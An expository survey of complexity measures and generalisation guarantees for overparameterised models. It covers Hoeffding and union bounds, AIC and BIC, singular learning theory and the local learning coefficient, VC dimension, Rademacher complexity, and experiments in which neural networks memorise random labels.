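# Complexity measures and generalisation guarantees for overparameterised models

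## What a generalisation guarantee promises

A generalisation guarantee is a mathematical bound on how much worse a trained model can do on fresh data than on its training data. Such guarantees are needed because an algorithm picks a model for its performance on a finite sample, and people then use the model on cases outside that sample. Most guarantees add a penalty to the model's training error, and the size of the penalty depends on a complexity measure. This is a number assigned to the trained model, or to the whole set of models the algorithm could have picked, and it is meant to bound or predict how much worse the model will do on fresh data.

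The oldest complexity measures suit small models. A modern neural network has so many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that it can often memorise its training data. The classical penalties for such a network are usually too large to be informative, even though the network may predict well on new data. Theorists have been trying to explain why these networks can predict well, and to find measures that better reflect how well they do.

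### Risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

A perfect record on the training data can be badly misleading, as Seldin (2025) shows in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* with a version of the following example. A college has 20,000 students, and someone wants to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day of the month. The training data are 10,000 random draws from the student list, each with the student's birthday. ID numbers carry no information about birthdays, so even a perfect fit to these data would not help predict the birthdays of students outside the sample.

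A hypothesis is any rule that turns an input into a prediction, here an ID number into "even" or "odd". Its loss on a case is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk of the rule is its expected loss on a fresh case from a stated distribution, which here is the chance of a wrong answer about a student picked at random from the list. Computing the risk requires knowing every birthday, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the 10,000 training cases. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk, and the hypothesis class is the set of all rules the algorithm could return.

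Now let the hypothesis class contain every possible lookup table with 20,000 entries, one per ID, each reading "even" or "odd". The entries are the parameters, and there are 2^20,000 such tables. An algorithm can copy the known birthdays into a table and fill the remaining entries arbitrarily. The resulting table interpolates the training data, which means it fits every example exactly, including noise such as a mistyped birthday. At least 10,000 entries remain free, so at least 2^10,000 tables fit equally well. The class is therefore overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many different ways.

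The finished table has an empirical risk of zero. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the table does no better than chance on the others, so its risk, and therefore its generalisation gap, is at least ½ × ½, or 25%.

### One rule, fixed in advance

Things go much better for a rule that somebody wrote down before seeing any data, say "an odd ID means an odd birthday". Call the rule h, its risk R(h) and its empirical risk R̂(h). Its losses on the n training cases, Z₁ to Zₙ, are independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose expected value is R(h), and R̂(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance that such an average falls below its expected value by ε or more:

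P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity is at least t with probability at most its expected value divided by t, for any positive t. For any positive λ, the event on the left occurs exactly when exp(λ × Σ(R(h) − Zᵢ)) is at least exp(λnε), so it is enough to bound the expected value of this exponential. Because the losses are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, and because each loss lies in an interval of length 1, each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

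Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee in its usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.012. The 95% confidence applies to the random draw of the sample, because the risk of h is a fixed number. The empirical risk will be more than 1.2 percentage points below that number in at most one sample out of twenty.

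### The price of choosing afterwards

Learning means choosing among several rules by their scores on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a rule chosen this way, because the choice depends on the same cases that are averaged to compute its score.

The standard repair is to cover every candidate beforehand. List M rules before seeing the data, and allow each of them a failure probability of only δ/M. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance that any of the M rules fails is at most M × δ/M = δ. Putting δ/M in place of δ in the formula gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M rules at once,

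R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + sqrt( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The guarantee covers every rule on the list, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm returns. With M = 1,000,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln M is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00084, and the penalty is the square root of that, about 0.029. This is wider than the 0.012 for a single rule because the bound for each rule can now have at most one chance in 20 million of failing.

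In the birthday example, an algorithm might choose from a million unrelated, worthless formulas for turning an ID into a guess, each with a risk of one half. Any one of them will probably have an error within a percentage point of 50% on the 10,000 training cases. But the best of the million will typically have an error of about 47.6% by luck alone, and an algorithm that minimises empirical risk will select it. The single-rule penalty of 1.2 points is too small to cover the 2.4 points of apparent skill that this selection produces, while the penalty of 2.9 points is large enough.

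As Seldin explains, the term ln M comes from considering M hypotheses instead of one. The penalty grows slowly with M at first, rising only from 0.029 to 0.039 when the number of rules goes from a million to a million million. It also shrinks slowly with more data, since halving it takes four times as many examples. Giving every rule an equal share δ/M is a choice, and bounds with a prior over hypotheses give some rules a larger share than others.

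The same two formulas apply to ordinary testing. A finished model is fixed before it is tested on fresh data, so 10,000 test cases estimate its risk to within 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many parameters it has. If a team compares twenty models on that test set and keeps the best, M is 20 and the penalty rises to 1.7 percentage points. Seldin warns that calling data a test set does not prevent selection bias. If someone dislikes a test result, trains a different kind of model and tests again, they have started to select on the test data, and the winning score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

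### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof used independence to turn the expected value into a product. Without independence, even a large sample can give a poor estimate of the risk. If the training file held 10,000 copies of one student's record, the average loss would be 0 or 1, and adding more copies would not bring it closer to the risk.

The guarantee also requires that the data the model is used on come from the same distribution as the training data. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically. The bound does not cover that situation, and guarantees under distribution shift need further assumptions.

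The loss must be bounded, and the penalty is proportional to that bound. Seldin describes a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire costs the house and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. Measuring loss in kroner instead of errors turns a penalty of 0.029 into about 87,000 kroner per case, the cost of more than forty false alarms. A guarantee that looked tight for the error rate is therefore nearly useless for bounding the owner's costs.

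Even when all of this holds, the guarantee concerns an average over cases. A rule with a risk of 1% may be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population. A small gap also doesn't mean a low risk. In the birthday problem, the rule that always answers "even" has almost no gap but is wrong half the time. Low risk requires a good rule in the class and an algorithm that finds it. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) recounts a "no free lunch" theorem that limits every learning algorithm: for each one, there is some distribution on which its expected risk approaches the best attainable risk as slowly as one likes.

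### When the penalty covers everything

For the lookup tables, M = 2^20,000, so ln M is about 13,863 and the penalty in the finite-class bound is 0.83. The guarantee is correct, since the true risk is at least 25% and may well lie below 83%, but guessing by coin toss gives a risk of 50%. For a college of 30,000 students and the same sample size, the penalty is 1.02. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) explains that such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds by definition, because no error rate exceeds 100%.

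More troublingly, the penalty does not depend on the task. Suppose the college hands out ID numbers in order of admission, and the question is whether a student arrived before or after a certain date. An algorithm could fill each empty entry of the table with the answer for the nearest ID in the sample. The table would again interpolate, and it would be wrong only about a few students admitted around the cut-off date, so its risk would be close to zero. But the class and the empirical risk are the same as before, so the bound is still 83%.

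*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a generalisation bound as one that holds for every distribution, sample size and confidence level. A formula that uses only M, n and δ must therefore allow for the birthday problem, even when the problem at hand is the easy one. A tighter bound must also depend on the data, the algorithm, or the particular rule that training produced.

### Certifying, explaining and choosing

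Complexity measures serve different purposes, and a measure that suits one may fail at another. One purpose is to certify a model, which means giving an upper bound on its risk that holds with high probability. A plain test set also does this well, so a certificate computed from training data is mainly attractive when, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes, there is too little data to hold some back.

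Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) point out that a test set gives a sharp estimate of risk but is almost worthless as a theory of generalisation, because the estimate depends on every detail of one set of weights and one data distribution. An explanation of why a model generalises should predict how the generalisation gap changes with the network's width or the amount of data.

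A valid bound may fail this test too. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum, and a bound on its risk that grows with the size of the learned weights. Halving all the weights after training halves the value of the formula but changes no classifications. The size of the weights may therefore correlate with the risk across normal training runs, but it cannot cause the risk.

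To be useful for choosing between models, a measure only has to rank them correctly. A measure that overstates every gap a hundredfold can still do this, though it is useless as a certificate. A certificate accurate to three points, however, cannot separate two models that differ by one. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) used this weaker standard when it compared 40 measures as predictors of the gap, some derived from theorems and others only from observation.

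Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, write that classical theory aimed both to give tight guarantees and to explain generalisation. They advise reading most current measures for deep networks as diagnostics rather than practical certificates. This advice seems right as a default, so a claim that a measure "works" is incomplete unless we know for which purpose.

### When large models are overparameterised

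The 2021 survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* calls deep learning models "always over-parameterized", meaning they have far more parameters than training samples. Berner and colleagues give a proposition showing that even a network with one hidden layer and as many hidden neurons as training examples can fit any labels exactly, provided the inputs are all different and the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial.

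Whether a large language model has more parameters than training examples depends on what counts as an example. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. A compute-optimal model is one whose size and amount of training text make the best use of a fixed computing budget. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio for such models at about 20 tokens per parameter. Many openly available models were trained on more tokens per parameter, because their developers wanted a smaller model that is cheaper to run. If each token counts as an example, a language model has fewer parameters than training examples.

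It does not interpolate them either. Finzi and colleagues give a typical training loss of around 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), equivalent to assigning the actual next token a probability of about 14%. Much of that loss is unavoidable because natural text is partly unpredictable.

Each token, however, depends on the ones before it, so a bound that assumes independent samples has to treat whole documents as the samples, and a document often contains thousands of tokens. A compute-optimal model with one billion parameters would train on 20 billion tokens. At 4,000 tokens per document, that is 5 million documents, or 200 parameters per document. Finzi and colleagues likewise say that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, which makes them heavily overparameterised by this count.

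## Penalties that count parameters

The oldest complexity measure is the number of parameters. Statisticians have a good argument that, for small models, every extra parameter makes predictions on new data less reliable, and they have derived penalties from it that take one line to compute. A second body of theory, from machine learning, instead measures how many different labellings a hypothesis class can produce.

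### Bias and variance

Suppose a teacher wants to predict exam marks from hours of study, using data on 200 students. Imagine that she could redraw the 200 students many times and fit a curve to each sample. At a given number of hours, the average of all these curves may differ from the true average mark, and that difference is the bias. The individual curves also scatter around their own average, and the mean square of the scatter is the variance. A fresh student's mark then adds noise of its own. The cross-products of these three deviations average to zero, because the fresh noise is independent of the sample and the scatter has mean zero. This leaves

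expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise variance

A straight line has a large bias if the true relationship is curved. A cubic can fit the curve, but it also fits more of the noise in the sample, so its predictions vary more from sample to sample. When least squares fits d coefficients to n examples with noise variance σ², the variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is σ²d/n. Each coefficient therefore adds σ²/n to the variance, whether or not it reduces the bias. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 marks and there are 200 students, each coefficient adds 0.5 squared marks, and it is worth including only if it lowers the squared bias by more than that.

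The first few coefficients usually remove most of the bias and later ones remove little, so the expected error first falls and then rises as the model grows. This is the bias-variance tradeoff. The formula σ²d/n holds only while d is at most n and the best fit is unique, so it does not cover overparameterised models.

### AIC and BIC

The teacher cannot redraw her sample, so she needs a penalty that she can compute from one fit. Let L̂ be the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, meaning the probability (or probability density) that the model assigns to them at its best parameter setting. The two standard criteria are

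AIC = 2d − 2 ln L̂

BIC = d ln n − 2 ln L̂

and a lower value is better for both. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates how badly the fitted model would predict a fresh sample of the same size, measured by −2 times the log-likelihood. Fitting d parameters raises the log-likelihood of the training data above that of the best possible setting by d/2 on average, and lowers the log-likelihood of a fresh sample by another d/2. The total optimism is d, and the factor of 2 is a convention.

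The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates −2 times the log of the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over all parameter settings, weighted by a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data. Drton and Plummer (2013) explain in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* that AIC aims at good prediction, while BIC is a quick but rather crude proxy for the probability that a model is the right one.

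The two can disagree. Suppose the teacher's straight line leaves an average squared residual of 105 and a cubic leaves 100. With normally distributed noise, −2 ln L̂ equals n times the log of that average, plus a constant shared by both models. The noise variance counts as a parameter, so the line has three and the cubic has five.

| Model | d | −2 ln L̂ (without the constant) | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
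| Straight line | 3 | 930.8 | 936.8 | 946.7 |
| Cubic | 5 | 921.0 | 931.0 | 947.5 |

The cubic has a clearly better AIC than the line but a slightly worse BIC. The BIC difference of 0.84 corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the line if both models were equally plausible beforehand. For a teacher who only wants good predictions, the cubic is the better choice. BIC's penalty per parameter is larger than AIC's once n reaches 8, and it grows with n. For a wide range of problems, this growth makes BIC consistent, meaning that with enough data it almost certainly selects the smallest true model among the candidates.

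### Where the derivation of BIC fails

Let w be the vector of d parameters, φ(w) the prior density, and Lₙ(w) the average log loss on the training data, which is the empirical risk when the loss is minus the log of the probability assigned to each case. The marginal likelihood is

∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

For large n, only settings close to the best one, ŵ, contribute much to this integral. Near ŵ the prior is almost constant and the loss looks like a bowl, so we can replace it with its second-order approximation Lₙ(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀJ(w − ŵ), where J is the matrix of second derivatives. The integrand is then a Gaussian curve, and the integral is

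exp(−n Lₙ(ŵ)) × φ(ŵ) × (2π/n)^(d/2) / sqrt(det J)

The negative log of the marginal likelihood is n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) ln n plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. Doubling it and dropping the bounded terms gives BIC. The term (d/2) ln n arises because the data determine each of the d parameters to within a distance proportional to 1/√n.

Now suppose many parameter settings give the same function. In a neural network, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. The loss then has a flat valley of minima instead of a single minimum. The determinant of J is zero there, so the formula divides by zero. The prior term φ(ŵ) has no clear meaning either, since there is no single ŵ.

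Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix (the expected curvature of the log loss) is always positive definite. All other models are singular. Neural networks are singular, and so in general are models with layers or hidden variables. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed, replaces the failed approximation with one that holds for both kinds of model under some technical conditions:

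−ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

Here w₀ is a parameter setting with the lowest risk in the class. The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and its multiplicity m is a whole number. Drton and Plummer note that λ is at most d/2 when the prior is smooth and positive everywhere. In regular models, λ equals d/2 and m is 1, which gives BIC again.

The coefficient λ measures how quickly good parameter settings become rare. As ε shrinks, the volume of settings whose risk is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, times a power of ln(1/ε) when m is above 1. A sample of n examples can hardly distinguish settings whose risks differ by less than about 1/n, so the marginal likelihood shrinks roughly like n^(−λ), and its negative log contains the term λ ln n. In a regular model, the good settings form an ellipsoid with a radius proportional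 to √ε in each of d directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2).

### Two parameters that count as one

The model y = abx plus noise has two parameters, a and b, and its predictions depend only on their product. Let the true product be zero, and let the prior be uniform on the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. With normal noise, the excess risk of a setting is proportional to a²b². An excess risk of at most ε therefore means that |ab| ≤ s, where s is proportional to √ε. The share of the square that satisfies this is

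s + s ln(1/s)

For small ε this behaves like √ε × ln(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The parameter count would give d/2 = 1.

For s = 0.01, the good settings fill 5.6% of the square, because they form a cross along both axes. In a regular model with the same two parameters, such as y = ax₁ + bx₂ with unrelated inputs and true values of zero, the good settings form a disc of radius 0.01 that covers less than 0.008% of the square. BIC gives both models the same penalty because they have the same number of parameters.

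Rewriting the first model as y = cx would remove the redundancy and give the correct λ of 1/2. Most singular models can't be rewritten this way, because the redundancy appears only for some true distributions. Drton and Plummer show this with a mixture of two normal distributions that has three parameters, namely the two means and the mixing weight. They simulated samples of 50 to 100 observations and plotted twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the likelihood under the true distribution, against ln n. BIC predicts a slope of −3. When the data came from two well-separated normals, the slope was −2.98. When they came from a single normal, it was −1.62, close to the −1.5 that singular theory predicts. The same model therefore has λ = 3/2 in the first case and λ = 3/4 in the second.

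Because of this dependence, the analyst would need to know the true distribution to compute the penalty used to find it. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids this problem. It averages n Lₙ(w) over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/ln n, and this average has the same leading terms as the exact answer. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) compares WBIC with BIC on a pair of causal models. At a regular point, both criteria clearly favoured the correct model. At a singular point, where the two models were nearly equivalent, WBIC scored them almost equally, while BIC leaned towards the sparser one.

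An excessive penalty can still lead to the right choice. Drton and Plummer point out that BIC remains consistent in many singular settings and was still a leading method for choosing the number of mixture components. Many different penalties would be consistent, so BIC's good choices are weak evidence that it measures complexity correctly.

### The local learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ also describes how well a Bayesian learner generalises. Such a learner averages predictions over all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior, and its expected risk exceeds the lowest attainable risk by about λ/n, compared with d/(2n) in a regular model. A small λ could therefore explain why some very large models predict well. But the result applies to Bayesian averaging, whereas ordinary training produces a single parameter setting.

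*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to a single trained network. Its coefficient λ(w*) describes how fast the volume of low-loss settings near a local minimum w* shrinks as the allowed excess loss ε decreases. Roughly, it is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small excess loss. Smooth, reversible changes of coordinates in parameter space don't change it, so neither do rescalings of the weights that leave the function the same.

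To estimate it, a program starts at w* and takes noisy gradient steps, with an added pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) along the way − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/ln n

In a bowl, each direction contributes ½ to this quantity, so the total is d/2. A perfectly flat direction contributes nothing, because moving along it does not raise the loss.

The best test uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, because theorists have worked out their true coefficients. The estimates matched the theory for networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with a lower estimate and a higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.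 This is a correlation across training settings, and the estimates can't be checked because ResNet18's true coefficient is unknown. Lau and colleagues therefore compare estimates only between similar networks, and say it is unknown whether the link to generalisation holds outside Bayesian learning.

In a more recent test on language models, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used saved copies from the training of the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The weights were rounded to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Within each model, copies with a higher estimated coefficient needed more levels, and the relationship was close to linear (R² of at least 0.98) over selected stretches of training. But both rose during training, as many other quantities would, so a close fit within one training run is weaker evidence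 than it appears.

The absolute values look wrong too. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues derive that each weight needs about λ/d × log₂(1/ε) bits. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion weights and their tolerance of ε = 0.5, this gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. They list this as a serious problem, along with the estimates' sensitivity to β. The theoretically correct β made sampling unstable, so they used another value. Exact values remain scarce even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds that agree with previously known values when there is a single input unit.

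A function with a low coefficient is also not necessarily simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function has a coefficient of 1/2, while the table has a coefficient of 1/16 because the output hardly changes when w is near zero. The coefficient measures how easily a given model represents a function, so a preference for low coefficients does not by itself explain why networks learn simple rules.

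### Counting labellings instead of parameters

Learning theorists took a different approach, which requires no prior and no assumption that the model is correct. The penalty in the previous section's finite-class bound grows with ln M, where M is the number of hypotheses. Linear classifiers have real-valued weights, so M is infinite. However, they can label any finite set of points in only finitely many ways, and classifiers that assign the same labels have the same empirical risk on those points.

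Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a bound on this observation. Their proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so what matters is S(2n), the largest number of label patterns that the class can produce on 2n points. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every hypothesis in the class at once,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + sqrt( (8/n) × (ln S(2n) + ln(4/δ)) )

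The VC dimension D of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. If D is at most 2n, then S(2n) is at most (2en/D)^D, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. A line can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be separated in all sixteen. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Linear classifiers with k inputs and an adjustable threshold have a VC dimension of k + 1, which is also their number of parameters. With ten inputs and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.28 for 10,000 examples and 0.034 for a million.

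The parameter count is also a fair guide to the VC dimension of ReLU networks, whose neurons output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian proved in 2017 that the largest VC dimension of such networks with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL ln(W/L) and WL ln W. At a fixed depth, this maximum therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

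If we ignore the factors for depth and the logarithm, a network with a million weights has a VC dimension of a million. With 50,000 training examples, the class can label some set of 100,000 points in every possible way, so S(2n) = 2^100,000 and ln S(2n) is about 69,315. The penalty is then 3.33, or 333%, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Better constants would not make it useful. If examples were drawn uniformly from those 100,000 points, some setting of the weights would be right on every training example and wrong on every other point. Its generalisation gap would be at least 50%, and a bound that covers the whole class has to allow for a gap that large.

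Rademacher complexity adapts the penalty to the actual inputs. Give each training input a random label of +1 or −1, find the hypothesis that best matches these labels, and record the average product of its predictions and the labels. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this number over random labels and samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rademacher complexity + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

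A single fixed rule has a complexity of 0. The million worthless formulas in the birthday example have a complexity of about 0.048, since the best of them gets 47.6% of random labels wrong. A class that can match any labels on the sample has a complexity of 1, which makes the bound vacuous again. Experiments that train networks on random labels test how close real networks come to a complexity of 1.

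### Choosing the size of the class

Structural risk minimisation, another idea of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, turns these bounds into a method for choosing a model. The analyst fixes a nested sequence of classes before seeing the data, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. The k-th class gets a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), so that these probabilities sum to δ. The analyst then picks the hypothesis with the smallest sum of empirical risk and penalty. Searching many classes raises the penalty only slightly. For the tenth class, it adds ln 110, or about 4.7, to the terms under the square root.

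A model can also favour simple curves without a restriction on its degree. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fitted three polynomials to each of three regression problems of varying complexity: one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its order. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others on every problem and at every sample size, although it had as many parameters as the unpenalised degree-15 polynomial. Wilson also disputes a textbook example in which the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. He attributes the result to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, and says that a prior favouring low orders could have supported a polynomial of any degree. BIC is the same under both priors, because its derivation drops the prior along with the other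 bounded terms.

### One parameter can be too many, and a million can be few

A penalty for one parameter would badly underestimate what the classifiers sign(sin(ax)) can memorise. They have a single parameter, a, but their VC dimension is infinite. For any finite number of points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, with the ith point at 10^−i, setting a = π(1 + Σ10^i) produces any chosen labels, where the sum runs over the points labelled negative. The decimal digits of a/π store the labels. For example, the labels +, −, + give a = 101π. At the three points, ax is then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and the sines are positive, negative and positive.

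Counting parameters can also overstate a model's complexity just as badly. A deep linear network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one output and no thresholds has 1,011,000 weights. Multiplying its matrices together leaves a weighted sum of the ten inputs, so the resulting classifier has a VC dimension of 10. With 50,000 examples, its penalty is 0.13, rather than the 3.33 obtained by using the number of weights as the VC dimension.

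### When a parameter count is justified

AIC and BIC require the model to be regular at the true distribution, or at the best approximation to it that the model contains. This means that a single parameter setting is best, that it lies away from the edge of the parameter space, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. The examples must be independent and far more numerous than the parameters, so that the quadratic approximation to the loss is accurate near that setting. AIC's penalty of 2d also requires the model to be close to the truth. BIC also requires a smooth prior that is positive around the best setting, and differences between models large enough to outweigh the terms it drops.

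A guarantee that covers the whole class requires a VC dimension close to the parameter count and a sample many times larger than both. Linear classifiers have a VC dimension close to their parameter count, and so, roughly, do ReLU networks of fixed depth. But when these networks are large enough to memorise their training data, the sample is too small for the guarantee.

The count must also include every choice that the data influenced. A regression on ten inputs, all chosen in advance and none redundant, can easily satisfy these conditions with 10,000 cases. BIC's penalty for the ten coefficients is then (10/2) × ln 10,000, or 46, on the log-likelihood scale. If the analyst instead picked the ten inputs from a thousand candidates because they fitted best, there were about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections, a number whose natural log is 54. The penalty for the search alone should therefore be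 larger than the penalty for the coefficients.

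## Why bounds on the whole model class fail for neural networks

A network with a million weights can represent a vast number of functions, but the training algorithm may be unable to find most of them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes a network's nominal capacity, which covers every function it can represent, from its effective capacity, which covers only those the algorithm can reach. If the effective capacity were small, the classical bounds would apply to the smaller class and might be tight enough to be useful.

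One way to test this is to give the algorithm labels that contain no pattern and see whether it can fit them.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did this with standard image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image). They also trained multilayer perceptrons, which have no such structure, with one or three hidden layers of 512 neurons. These networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million weights, or 24 to 35 per training image. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand categories, they trained the full-size Inception V3.

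Each network was trained once on the true labels and once on random ones. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, for networks trained without any explicit regulariser.

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
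| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 99.5 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for random labels as for the true labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They also corrupted the images instead of the labels, either by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffling each image differently, or replacing the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training data. They even began to fit the noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from each other than photographs from the same class do.

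In further experiments, only some of the labels were random. As the proportion of random labels increased, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. They were therefore learning from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any outputs for n different inputs of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line at n different points x₁ < … < xₙ. It then places the threshold of the first neuron just below x₁, the threshold of the second between x₁ and x₂, and so on. Each neuron outputs zero for inputs below its threshold, so we can choose the first neuron's outgoing weight to get the first output right, then the second neuron's to correct the second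 output without disturbing the first, and likewise for the rest. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training also finds weights that memorise the data.

### The same penalty for learning and memorising

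The finite-class bound gave the birthday and admission-date problems the same penalty. Likewise, any penalty that ignores the labels is the same for true and random labels, even if it depends on the hypothesis class, the training algorithm, the sample size and the images. On random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of zero and a risk of 90%, so the penalty must be at least 0.9 for the bound to hold. The penalty is therefore at least 0.9 for the true labels too, although the network's test error on them is only about 14%.

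This argument applies to the parameter count, the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity, which the random-label results show is close to its maximum of 1. It also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss on any case. Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm rather than the class, but it must hold for every possible training set, including those with random labels.

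A small effective capacity cannot explain generalisation here either. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, an algorithm that could reach only a simple class of functions would have had a high training error on the random labels. A penalty that distinguishes between training on true labels and training on random ones must depend on the labels, either directly or through the weights that the network learned from them.

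### Removing the regularisers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether three explicit regularisers could explain the good results on true labels. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops.

The small Inception network reached a test accuracy of 89.1% on CIFAR-10 with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.8% without them. Regularisation made a larger difference on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.8% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, 73.0% with data augmentation alone, and 59.8% with none of the three. Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 still fitted 91.2% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay, although AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

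Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary for good generalisation nor enough to ensure it. This is fair if "good" means far better than chance, since random guessing on ImageNet is right only 0.1% of the time. But the generalisation gap is about 40 percentage points for the unregularised ImageNet network and about 48 for the three-layer perceptron on CIFAR-10. It is puzzling that these networks learn so much when they could have memorised all the training data, even when the gap is large.

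### Why the classical theorems are still true

None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which concern uniform convergence, where the empirical risk is close to the risk for every hypothesis in a class at once. For classification, a finite capacity measure such as the VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that an algorithm can generalise well without such a guarantee, because a rich class may happen to suit the distributions that occur in practice. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes a similar point, that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

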